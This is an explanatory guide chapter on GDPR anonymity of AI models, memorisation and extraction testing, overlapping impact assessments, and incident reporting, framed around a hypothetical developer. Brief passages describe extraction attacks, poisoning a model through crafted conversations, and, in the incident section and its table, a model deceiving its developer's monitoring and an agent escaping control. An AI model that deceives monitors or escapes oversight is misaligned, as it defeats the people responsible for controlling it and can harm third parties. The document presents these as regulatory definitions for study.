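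The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) update the general test for anonymous data. They explain that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what each can do with them. Data meet the guidelines' three criteria if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about that person. Data that fail any of the criteria need further analysis.

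Inference is the most relevant criterion for AI models. In principle, the San Francisco company could check for it by comparing two versions of its model, one trained with the teacher's blog and one without it. If only the first version can produce her diagnosis, the answer relies on her data. If both versions guess that she speaks Portuguese, the guess comes from general knowledge about people in Porto and is not evidence that the model contains her data. No company could afford to retrain a frontier model for each person in its data, so in practice companies have to approximate this comparison with tests.

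The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The GDPR's definition of personal data may also change. SKW Schwarz (2026), a German law firm, reported in July that negotiations on amending the regulation had touched on it.

### The documents behind an anonymity claim

In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB lists what authorities should ideally find in a developer's file:

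- any DPIA, or the decision that none was necessary
- advice from the company's data protection officer
- the measures taken during design to make people harder to identify, including for each source of training data, with the relevant web addresses and an account of the attacks the company considered
- the measures taken at later stages of the model's life
- evidence that the model resists attacks, including who tested it, when, how and how thoroughly, and the results
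- what the developer told its customers and the people concerned about remaining risks.

The evidence on attacks may include the ratio of training data to parameters. If the San Francisco company's model has 780 billion parameters and was trained on 43 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 55 tokens per parameter. The company can take both figures from its Model Documentation Form. A high ratio makes it less plausible that the model stores most of its training text, but it could still have memorised passages that appeared on many pages.

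If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures to anonymise its model, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle. An unsupported claim of anonymity can therefore put a developer in breach even if nobody has extracted anything from its model.

### What the tests measure

| Test | What it measures | Example of a successful attack |
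|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | How much better than chance a tester can tell whether a record was in the training data | The tester correctly concludes that a company trained its model on a particular patient's file |
| Extraction | How much training data a tester can get the model to reproduce | The model completes a web page with the author's real phone number |
| Model inversion | How closely a tester can reconstruct features of the training data from the model's outputs or parameters | The tester produces a recognisable image of someone's face from a face recognition model |

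"Regurgitation" means that a model's output reproduces training data, whether or not anyone was trying to extract them.

Membership tests and extraction tests reveal different things about a person. Membership in a hospital's training data suggests that someone was a patient there, but membership in a crawl of 20 million websites reveals very little. For a general-purpose language model, extraction is usually easier to connect to a concrete harm than membership is.

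A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the test may have been poor. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren et al., 2026) argues that developers should validate privacy tests as laboratories validate measuring instruments, by trying them on cases where the answer is known. If a membership test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, it will flag about one of 1,000 training records by chance even if the model leaks nothing. A real leak affecting several of those people might not stand out.

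Differential privacy, a training method that usually adds random noise, can also provide evidence. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the model. The limit applies to any attack, including those not yet invented, which is valuable for weights that a company cannot recall. But stronger protection makes the model less accurate, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said how strong it must be.

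Documenting how a company built a model costs less than attack testing, but it doesn't measure whether the model contains personal data. Findata, the Finnish authority for the reuse of health data, relies largely on such documentation. Applicants complete a questionnaire before a model can leave a secure environment, and attack testing is one of many questions on it. That may be enough for a simple statistical model with a few coefficients, but it would be weak evidence for a frontier model.

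### What a measured rate can show

Suppose the company's training data contain the phone numbers of 10 million people. The company picks 3,000 of these people at random, queries the model 100 times about each, and never gets a correct number.

With no successes in 3,000 cases, the company can be 95% confident that this attack would work on fewer than about 0.1% of the people, or up to about 10,000 of the 10 million. The result shows that leakage is uncommon, but it does not rule out a significant risk for some people. A random sample could also miss those at greatest risk, such as someone whose number appears on thousands of copied pages. Brännvall and colleagues recommend reporting results for the most vulnerable records as well as the average.

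The number of queries also affects whether a test finds personal data. Suppose a certain question about the teacher makes the model state her diagnosis in one answer out of 10,000. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the diagnosis at least once is therefore 0.01% with one query, about 10% with 1,000 and about 95% with 30,000.

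A determined person could send 30,000 queries with a short program. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB considers that time and cost would not generally prevent people from using existing techniques, and it expects AI agents to lower the cost further.

The attacker must also recognise the right answer. In 30,000 attempts, the true diagnosis would appear about three times. If the other answers named dozens of different illnesses, the attacker would have no good reason to pick the true one. In a similar EDPB example, someone correctly infers one employee's salary from a dataset but can only guess whose salary is right. That technique does not defeat anonymity. If the model instead usually declined to answer, and named only one illness when it did answer, the attacker could be much more confident.

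### Recent results on memorisation

Language models memorise some of their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences. The range is wide partly because a model can complete some text correctly without having memorised it.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, controlled for this by comparing text from the training data with similar text published later. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 50 exactly. It did so for 0.74% of the training passages, against a false positive rate of about 0.04%.

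When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it succeeded for 7.54% of the training passages, but the false positive rate rose to 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore have been ordinary prediction. A developer that reports a high memorisation rate from very short passages may be overstating it.

The same researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on whole books. They found evidence that it had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but someone making up to 100,000 attempts at each passage could reliably obtain only 12.3% of the book word for word. They found almost no memorisation of another book in the training data, a difference that an average across books would have hidden.

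The gap between 68.5% and 12.3% matters legally because the GDPR test depends on what people can obtain by reasonably likely means. Some memorised passages would take more than 10^21 random attempts to produce. But Cooper and colleagues note that another search method can find some improbable passages with about as much computation as 20 attempts, so a passage that seems out of reach with one method may still be extractable with another.

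Safeguards on commercial chatbots do not always prevent extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted 76.8% of a popular novel from one 2025 model and 70.3% of it from another, without bypassing either model's safeguards. Most of their experiments across several models and books recovered 10% or less.

Famous novels are a poor guide to how much models memorize about private individuals, because the internet contains many copies of the novels. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the text that came before email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, in 32 languages. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

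Most of these successes were easy guesses. On average, about 90% of a correctly completed email address already appeared in the prompt, for example because the prompt contained the person's name and employer. Some phone numbers differed by only a digit or two from a fax number in the prompt. When Luo and colleagues excluded such cases, the success rate fell almost to zero. Membership inference worked little better than chance.

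This control fits the draft guidelines well, since a guess that anyone could make from a name does not rely on the person's data. But the models were small by current standards, and each completion test used a single attempt. Another study, *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), which examines the Pythia models, warns that people can obtain memorised personal information without complex attacks. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), larger models reproduced more personal data in total.

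Together, these results make it unlikely that a typical person's contact details are easy to extract from a large model, but they do not rule out that some people's are. None of the tests covers the frontier models of late 2026, so a developer would need results for its own model.

### How authorities differ

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model itself contains no personal data, because it breaks text into fragments and stores only mathematical relationships between them. On this view, storing a model is not processing under the GDPR, and people's rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, not to the model. The EDPB took a different view in its opinion five months later.

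France's data protection authority, the CNIL, follows the EDPB more closely. In guidance from 2025, the CNIL advises developers to analyse whether people could extract personal data from a model. It considers that the GDPR will often apply to models because they memorise some of their training data.

The Hamburg argument is right that a model is unlike a database. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) also notes that memorised information may not exist as a separate record that anyone can inspect or delete. But the EDPB's answer is persuasive because encoded information can still relate to a person if someone can recover it. The extraction of long passages from Llama 3.1 is hard to reconcile with the idea that only general relationships between fragments survive training.

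Authorities could continue to differ, since each one assesses individual models itself. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* notes that they do not always agree on general principles of anonymisation. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU authority for many large technology companies, will be the main reader of their evidence. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its voluntary engagement with companies before they launch products, so it may ask about this evidence before a model's release.

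Since 2025, California's privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which partly settles whether a model can contain personal data.

### What privacy tests share with safety evaluations

A developer can run privacy tests and safety evaluations on the same computers, but it needs separate test material and separate conclusions.

| Element | Safety evaluation | Privacy test | Can one serve for both? |
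|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Software that sends prompts and records answers | The same | Yes |
| Model version | Often both the released version and one without safeguards | The same, plus the weights if outsiders will receive them | Yes, if the records identify each version |
| Test material | Tasks such as hacking challenges | Training records and similar records from outside the training data | No |
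| Logs | Prompts, answers and settings | The same, but they may contain real people's data | Partly; privacy logs need tighter access |
| Pass criterion | A threshold that the company sets for severe harm | An insignificant likelihood of obtaining any person's data | No |
| Main reader | AI Office, state agencies and the public | Data protection authority | No |

The version without safeguards is useful for testing both what a model has memorised and what it can do, because refusals can hide either.

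Safety and data protection assessments have different pass criteria, so they can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. If testers extracted five people's phone numbers, the result would have little effect on an assessment of catastrophic risk, but it could defeat a claim that the model is anonymous.

Timing also matters more for privacy tests because they compare the model's output with its training data. A company can't repeat that comparison after deleting the raw pages, so it should finish the tests before the deletion date listed in its record of processing and keep a detailed report. Brännvall and colleagues recommend that the report state the assumed attacker, the uncertainty of the result, how the testers validated the method and what would require a new assessment. They also recommend that the testers be sufficiently independent of the decision to release the model.

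### When a system card and a privacy file disagree

Suppose the San Francisco company writes in its system card that the model "rarely reproduces training text" and in its data protection file that the model "contains no personal data". For the system card, it tested the model on 10,000 passages from its crawl, and the model completed ten of them exactly (0.1%).

Whether the two statements conflict depends on what the ten passages contain. If all ten came from software licences and nineteenth-century poems, both statements could be true. The company would still need much better evidence for the second statement, because failing to extract the other 9,990 passages does not show that they cannot be extracted.

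Suppose one of the ten was an email signature with a woman's name and mobile number. If the model could not have guessed the number from the prompt, and an outsider could obtain it with a realistic number of queries, the statement in the data protection file is false, even though "rarely" is still a fair description in the system card.

The company might reply that its chatbot now blocks phone numbers, but it would still have to show that nobody was reasonably likely to extract the number from the weights.

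When a user asks a general-purpose chatbot about a member of a national parliament, it will often give correct biographical facts that it learned in training. The developer could argue that facts about famous people are general knowledge, which the draft guidelines exclude. That argument would be harder to make about a local councillor whose name appears on a few dozen web pages.

A more defensible entry in the data protection file would be:

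"The model may retain some personal data from its training. In a test of 10,000 passages, it reproduced one person's phone number. We now block such answers, but we do not claim that the model is anonymous."

The company would then treat the finished model as containing personal data and prepare its GDPR documents on that basis. The test results would still be useful, because the EDPB counts measures that limit memorisation among the safeguards a company can rely on when it weighs its interests against those of the people in its training data.

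## Impact assessments

A developer whose model may contain personal data has to justify using that data. Under the GDPR, it does this mainly through a legitimate interests assessment and a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Three other assessments look similar: the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under the AI Act, the risk assessment under California's privacy regulations, and the assessment of systemic or catastrophic risk under the laws on frontier models.

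In all five assessments, a company describes what it plans to do, works out who could be harmed and decides whether its precautions are good enough. The table shows how the assessments differ.

| Assessment | Trigger | Who writes it | When | Who receives it | Whose harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA (GDPR, Article 35) | Processing likely to put people's rights at high risk | Controller | Before processing starts; review if the risk changes | Nobody routinely; the data protection authority if a high risk remains | Individuals affected by the processing |
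| Legitimate interests assessment (GDPR, Article 6(1)(f)) | Reliance on legitimate interests as the legal basis | Controller | Before processing starts | Nobody routinely, but the company must tell people which interests it relies on | People whose data the company uses |
| FRIA (AI Act, Article 27) | First use of certain high-risk AI systems | Deployer, if it is a public body, provides public services, or uses AI for credit scoring or for life or health insurance | Before first use, from December 2027 | National market surveillance authority | People and groups affected by the system |
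| California privacy risk assessment | Any of six listed activities | Business | Before the activity starts; review every three years | Summary information to the privacy agency; full report on request | California residents |
| Frontier risk assessment | A model with systemic risk (EU), or the developer's own framework (US states) | Provider or large frontier developer | During development and before release | AI Office; the public and state agencies in summary | Society as a whole |

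### When a company needs a DPIA

Article 35 of the GDPR gives three examples of processing that needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA): using sensitive data on a large scale, monitoring public places on a large scale, and evaluating people automatically to make serious decisions about them. National authorities publish lists of other cases.

For types of processing that are not listed, EU guidance from 2017 sets out nine criteria, and processing that meets two of them will usually need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The criteria include new technology, large scale, sensitive data, combined datasets and vulnerable people. A frontier developer's web crawl meets at least three of the nine.

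A DPIA must contain at least:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest the company relies on
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures that will reduce those risks and show compliance.

The company must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. One DPIA can cover several similar activities with similar risks. The company should review the DPIA if the risk changes, for example before it connects a text chatbot to users' email.

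Companies do not have to publish DPIAs. If a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the company to consult its data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can take another six for complex cases. An authority can also demand a DPIA during an investigation.

### The three-step test for legitimate interests

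The GDPR requires one of six legal bases for every use of personal data. Consent is one, but a company that crawls 20 million websites cannot ask everyone mentioned on them, so private developers often rely on another basis, legitimate interests.

The GDPR does not use the term "legitimate interests assessment". The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* on legitimate interests as a legal basis, finalised on 10 November 2026, tell controllers to assess and document, before processing begins, three conditions that must all be met.

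1. The company, or someone else, is pursuing a legitimate interest. The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective", which rules out a speculative one. Building a chatbot that answers medical questions more accurately could qualify. Keeping web pages in case they prove useful would not.
2. The company needs to process personal data for that interest. If it could reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively in a way that intrudes less on people's rights, it cannot rely on this legal basis. It must also take account of the GDPR's basic principles, such as using no more data than necessary.
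3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the company's interest. The company must consider the nature and source of its interest, the effects on people, what they could reasonably expect, and any measures that limit the impact.

The third condition is hardest to meet in the case of the teacher in Porto who blogged about her cancer treatment. She published the posts herself, so she expected strangers to read them, but she may not have expected a company to train a commercial model on them, and their subject is very private.

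Even if the company passed the test, it would also need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, because her posts contain health information, which is a special category of data. A legitimate interests assessment alone is therefore not enough.

#### What changed in the final guidelines

The final text is somewhat more favourable to companies than the 2024 draft. According to *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* (Wery, 2026), the final text gives more recognition to commercial interests, though some interests weigh more than others. The benefits of the processing now count in the balance, as do safeguards that the GDPR already requires.

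The point about safeguards matters for AI developers because the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models had distinguished mitigating measures from those a company must adopt anyway. Encrypting data and deleting them on time would therefore have counted for little as mitigation. The Board published its draft guidelines on web scraping in July 2026, before the change, and has not yet explained how the two will work together.

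Wery also reports that authorities should not unduly replace a company's assessment with their own if the company acted reasonably, though he considers it unclear how far this deference goes. It can help a company only if the company recorded its reasoning at the time.

The EDPB has published a flowchart of the assessment as an annex to the guidelines. It should help companies avoid missing a step, but the balancing still depends on the facts.

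### The FRIA

The organisation that uses an AI system is responsible for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), because the system's risks depend on where it is used. Article 27 of the AI Act applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for most of the high-risk uses in Annex III. It also applies to any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

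The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then report the results to the national market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems.

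A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) can cover harm that has little to do with personal data. If a benefits office uses a system that makes more mistakes with claims written in poor French, the office should address those mistakes in its FRIA even if it handles every claimant's data securely.

A frontier developer will rarely write a FRIA, but its customers will need information from it about the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks.

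### California's privacy risk assessment

Since 1 January 2026, California's privacy regulations have required businesses to assess six kinds of activity that the state considers a significant risk to privacy:

- selling or sharing personal information
- processing sensitive personal information
- using automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, education, jobs or healthcare
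- inferring certain characteristics of job applicants, workers or students by systematically observing them
- inferring such characteristics from people's presence in sensitive places, such as clinics
- using personal information to train technology that makes significant decisions, recognises faces or emotions, verifies identity, or profiles people physically or biologically.

Training a general-purpose language model is not on the list, but it can still need an assessment if it involves a listed activity, most likely processing sensitive information.

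The regulations are unusually specific about what an assessment must contain. A business must state its purpose precisely, and the regulations give "to improve our services" as an example that is too general. It must identify the minimum personal information it needs, the approximate number of people involved, how long it will keep the information and who else will receive it. It must set out the benefits of the processing, the possible harm to privacy and the safeguards, and state whether it will go ahead. It must also record who approved the assessment.

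The stated goal of the California assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing if the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits. This resembles the third step of the European legitimate interests assessment, but the California regulations expressly count benefits to the business, consumers, other stakeholders and the public. They also apply even if people have consented, whereas a European company that relies on consent does not need a legitimate interests assessment.

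If an activity changes materially, the business must update its assessment within 45 days. By 1 April 2028, it must tell the California Privacy Protection Agency how many assessments it carried out in 2026 and 2027 and which kinds of personal information they covered. An executive must confirm this under penalty of perjury. If the agency or the Attorney General asks for the full reports, the business must provide them within 30 days.

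The duty will also apply to many companies that buy AI products. VentureBeat's *DataGrail report finds your vendor may be sending data to AI models* describes a survey of AI systems whose vendors had disclosed risk factors. Of these systems, 16.5% processed sensitive data such as health or financial information, and 20.7% could be used for automated decisions. DataGrail sells privacy software, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but vendors' own disclosures probably understate it.

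### Why a frontier safety assessment is not a DPIA

Developers use frontier safety assessments to work out whether a model could cause harm on a massive scale. Such an assessment can be thorough without addressing whether a particular use of personal data is necessary and proportionate for the people concerned, which developers work out in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

The clearest gap is necessity. Safety evaluators test a model that has already been trained. They may find that it cannot help anyone build a weapon and that its safeguards resist attack, without considering whether the company needed personal data such as a teacher's medical history to train it.

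The scale of harm differs too. Suppose 40 million people use a chatbot, and training on their conversations leads the model to reveal secrets belonging to 400 of them. Some might lose a job or a marriage, but the harm would be far below the state laws' threshold for a catastrophe. In a DPIA, 400 such disclosures would be a serious problem, and even one would deserve attention.

The two assessments sometimes conflict. A developer might decide to keep every conversation for two years to look for people planning biological attacks. It would list this as a safeguard in its safety assessment but as a risk in its DPIA, because it would be storing the private conversations of millions of people who are not planning attacks. The developer would have to show why two years is necessary and why it could not keep only the conversations that its classifiers flag.

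The distinction between safety assessments and data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) is less sharp under the EU's Code of Practice, because the systemic risks it covers can include risks to fundamental rights, including privacy. A model that let anyone identify strangers from photographs could plausibly raise such a risk. The company would then assess the model's possible effects on society under the Code, but it would still need a DPIA for the photographs it used in training.

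A safety assessment is also a poor substitute for a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) because it comes too late. A DPIA for a web crawl is due before the crawl starts, when there is no model to test.

### Training on user conversations

The company in San Francisco now wants to train its next model on conversations with its chatbot, starting in March 2027. It has 40 million adult users in the EU and 5 million in California. It will leave out conversations from business customers such as the hospital in Lyon, whose data it handles as a processor. The teacher in Porto has asked the chatbot about the side effects of her treatment.

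#### The DPIA and the legitimate interests assessment

The company needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) because its plan involves a new technology and a very large number of people, some of whose conversations will contain sensitive data. It also needs a legitimate interests assessment unless it asks users for consent. Both must be ready before March.

The necessity question has practical consequences here. The company should find out whether volunteers' conversations or invented ones would work as well, and how many real ones it needs. The result might read:

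"We want the chatbot to understand questions as people really type them. We first trained a small model on invented conversations, but these lacked the spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences that cause most errors. Training on two million real conversations fixed the problem, and adding more made no measurable difference. We will therefore use two million and delete our training copy after six months."

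This passage could go into both documents. In it, the company also commits to using far fewer conversations than it holds, which it could not have done in an assessment written after training.

The balancing needs more thought. Many users know that AI companies learn from conversations, but some will have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else. The company could tell users six weeks in advance, offer a simple way to object, remove names and contact details, and exclude accounts that appear to belong to children. It should apply objections before training begins, because it is difficult to remove one person's influence from a finished model.

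The teacher's question about side effects needs separate treatment as health data. The company can try to filter out such conversations or ask for explicit consent to use them. If it filters them, it should report in the DPIA how many sensitive conversations the filter misses in a test, since a filter that catches 99% of them could still let through thousands.

#### Conversations that include other people's messages

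Some users let the chatbot read their email so that it can answer messages or plan a trip. The emails contain information about friends and colleagues who may never have used the chatbot and don't know that it has read their messages.

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several technology companies had planned to train models on data from private messages, obtained through AI agents and similar tools, but had since committed not to (DPC, 2026). The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. It also told the companies not to use special category data for training unless they fully comply with the law.

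The statement does not rule out all training on conversations. The DPC reminds people that they can opt out of model training, which would make little sense if it considered all such training unlawful. But the company in San Francisco should exclude from training anything its chatbot reads in a connected inbox, and record in its DPIA how it does so. A friend's email that a user pastes into the chat window to ask what it means will be harder to deal with, because the company holds it as part of an ordinary conversation. The friend is still in the same position as someone whose email the chatbot reads in a connected inbox.

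#### The other three assessments

California probably requires a risk assessment as well, because some conversations will reveal sensitive information, such as users' health or immigration status. It would be safer for the company to write the assessment than to argue that California's privacy statute is more lenient if a business does not use such information to infer things about people. Two million conversations are involved, and the regulator can ask the company for its reasons. The passage above is specific enough to serve as the statement of purpose, but the company would need to add figures for Californians, the benefits, and the names of those who approved the plan.

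The company does not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), because it is not deploying a high-risk system. The hospital in Lyon must write one if it provides public services and, from 2028, uses a system built on the new model to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The main risk to assess would be that patients wait too long because the system ranks them wrongly. The training conversations would matter only indirectly, for example if the model understands older people less well because few of them use the chatbot.

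The frontier risk assessment covers the new model as a whole, and the company would have to write it whether or not it trained on conversations. If it did, the assessment could include two risks from that training. Real conversations might improve the model's abilities in a dangerous field, which the usual safety evaluations should detect. Outsiders might also send the chatbot thousands of carefully written messages to plant a hidden behaviour in the next model.

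#### What the company can reuse

The five assessments share some material. The table starts from the DPIA, because it describes the data most fully, and shows how each part of the DPIA would be treated in the other four.

| Part of the DPIA | Legitimate interests assessment | California assessment | Frontier assessment | Hospital's FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the chatbot and the new model | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse, adding the model's capabilities | Adapt to the emergency system |
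| Data flows: where conversations come from, who sees them, when the company deletes them | Reuse in short form | Reuse, with figures for Californians | One or two sentences | Write afresh for patients' data |
| Why the company needs real conversations | Reuse | Reuse, adding the minimum information needed | Not required | Not required |
| Misuse, such as someone extracting a user's secrets | Reuse | Reuse | Write afresh for weapons, cyberattacks and other severe risks | Write afresh for misuse in the hospital |
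| Security measures | Reuse | Reuse | Reuse in part, adding protection of the weights | Reuse in part |
| Remaining risk and decision | Write afresh | Write afresh | Write afresh | Write afresh |

The first three columns show that one team could prepare the privacy documents together. The team should be more careful about combining analyses of misuse. A DPIA and a frontier assessment may both include the risk that an attacker gets around the model's safeguards, but the attacker in the DPIA wants the teacher's diagnosis, while the one in the frontier assessment wants a recipe for a nerve agent. The company can reuse its evidence on how easily people bypass the safeguards, but must analyse the consequences separately.

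Companies should never copy the statement of remaining risk from one assessment to another, because a sentence such as "we consider the remaining risk low" is true or false only for a specific harm and group of people.

The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, follows a similar approach. It starts with a single description of the data, the processing, the AI system and the organisations involved. Separate tests then determine whether the project needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA. The DPIA part includes entries on the lawfulness of training AI and on the opinions of the people concerned. Even with a shared description, the template is 64 pages long. The AI Act also lets a FRIA build on an existing DPIA.

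### What the Irish regulator found

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has probably read more of these documents than any other authority. Its September 2026 review covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. In that time, it engaged with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services and assessed thousands of pages of risk assessments and other compliance documents, according to *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026). The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X.

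Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI now accounts for a quarter of the Irish DPC's engagement with companies, and that generative AI products account for 79% of that quarter. Generative AI therefore makes up about a fifth of the total.

Most of these engagements ended with recommendations from the regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The most common subjects were how companies used legitimate interests to justify AI training and how they informed people. Transparency was an issue in 72% of the supervision decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

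The regulator criticised several kinds of notice:

- notices that are difficult to find
- notices that do not address the users concerned
- notices attached to features that those people do not actually use
- notices that arrive after the processing has begun.

Companies cannot repair the last failing afterwards. Woollacott quotes the regulator as telling them that "no amount of post-processing transparency" removes the duty to inform people beforehand. Some companies thought they had a good reason to say little. For example, describing a fraud detection system could help criminals avoid it.

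The 72% figure is based on companies that had engaged with the regulator, often before a launch, so they are not a random sample of developers. It also measures how often an issue arose, not how serious it was. It is still a useful warning, because transparency is one of the easier duties to plan for. A company that has described its data flows properly in a DPIA already has most of what it needs for a notice.

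#### Assessments that failed

An incomplete DPIA can breach Article 35. Matheson's *World Data Protection Day 2026* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator found the country's Department of Social Protection in breach because it had left required details out of its DPIA for a public services card that used facial matching.

A company can also fail to do what its assessments describe. X gave the regulator both a DPIA and a legitimate interests assessment while developing its AI model Grok, according to IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report*. In 2024 the regulator still went to court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts, the first time it had used its power to seek an injunction. It argued that X had started training before protections such as an opt-out were in place for all users. X agreed to stop using the disputed posts.

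PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* describes a review of past decisions by data protection authorities in which most controllers relying on legitimate interests failed the balancing step. Some had not even carried out the assessment before they started processing data. These decisions predate the final guidelines. A few companies might do better now that benefits and existing safeguards count in the balancing, but the new text would not help those that assessed too late.

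The regulator's involvement does not amount to approval. According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, Meta and LinkedIn both had to improve their notices, use less data and protect under-18s when they trained models on European users' data, but the regulator has not found either company's processing compliant. The regulator also reviewed OpenAI's DPIA for ChatGPT Agent before the feature launched in the EU. Early review lets a developer change a product while changes are still easy to make.

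### What the GDPR reform would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. That package is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

The proposal would replace the national DPIA lists with two EU-wide lists, one of processing that requires a DPIA and one of processing that does not. It would also introduce a common template and a common method. The EDPB would draft the lists, template and method, and the Commission could then review and adopt them. A DPIA would still be required when processing is likely to pose a high risk to people, and its four required contents would stay the same.

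The reform is still some way from becoming law. The member states agreed their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once Parliament has agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The wording on DPIAs could change before or during those negotiations.

The Council's position would also affect what developers write in their assessments. It keeps the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. It would allow some use of sensitive data to train AI, with new safeguards, and clarify the legal basis for training. If those clauses remain in the final law, the company in San Francisco might more easily address the health information that its filter misses.

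#### Arguments for and against

The main argument for common lists is that a chatbot usually launches in many countries at once, so its developer now has to check several national lists that word similar activities differently. A single template would also let authorities compare DPIAs more easily. Ireland's European affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, argues that the package as a whole will reduce compliance costs while keeping its policy goals. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* notes that the EU's data protection bodies support common templates but strongly oppose a narrower definition of personal data.

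One objection to giving the Commission the last word is that it could add a type of AI training to the list of exempt processing against the EDPB's advice. Data protection authorities are independent, while the Commission also has the task of promoting European industry. A mistake in a common list would apply across the EU, not just in one country like a mistake in a national list.

Another risk is that companies will fill in a template without thinking. The decisions on legitimate interests suggest that companies struggle most with judgement, which a template cannot supply. A template could help with omissions like those in the Irish public services card case, because an empty box is easy to notice.

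Some of this may not need legislation. The EDPB already plans to publish templates for DPIAs and legitimate interests assessments, according to Forvis Mazars. The reform would add legal force and, more importantly, the common lists. The case for legislating the lists seems stronger than the case for legislating a template, provided that the exempt list stays short and the EDPB's advice has real influence.

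Developers should not wait for the rules to change, because a company that wants to start training on conversations in March 2027 will almost certainly have to write its DPIA under the current rules and check the current national lists.

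## Incident and data breach reports

When something goes wrong, a developer may have to report it to several authorities within days or even hours. The reportable event is a "critical safety incident" under the state laws on frontier models, a "serious incident" under the AI Act and a "personal data breach" under the GDPR. One event can meet all three definitions, but many meet only one.

### What counts as an incident or a breach

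Under California's SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of these events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and a death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and a death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

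New York and Illinois law is otherwise similar to California's but sets shorter deadlines, according to METR.

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system has directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches, but the Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious ones, including theft of a model's weights.

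A personal data breach is a failure of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. It can be accidental and need not cause harm. A company that trains on a blog without a lawful basis infringes the GDPR, but this is not a personal data breach because no security has failed.

| Event | Critical safety incident (US states) | Serious incident (AI Act and Code) | Personal data breach (GDPR) |
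|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes its developer's control and locks the Lyon hospital's patient records; a patient dies because doctors cannot see her allergies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A flaw lets chatbot users read other people's conversations about their health | No | Probably, as an infringement of fundamental rights rules | Yes |
| Criminals steal a model's weights and use the model in an attack that injures several people | Yes | Yes | Only if the weights contain personal data |
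| Criminals steal the weights, but police recover them before anyone uses the model | No | Yes, under the Code | Only if the weights contain personal data |
| A model deceives the company's monitoring during internal use, which shows a much higher risk of catastrophe, but causes no harm | Yes | Probably not | No |
| An employee emails a list of 2,000 customers to the wrong address | No | No | Yes |

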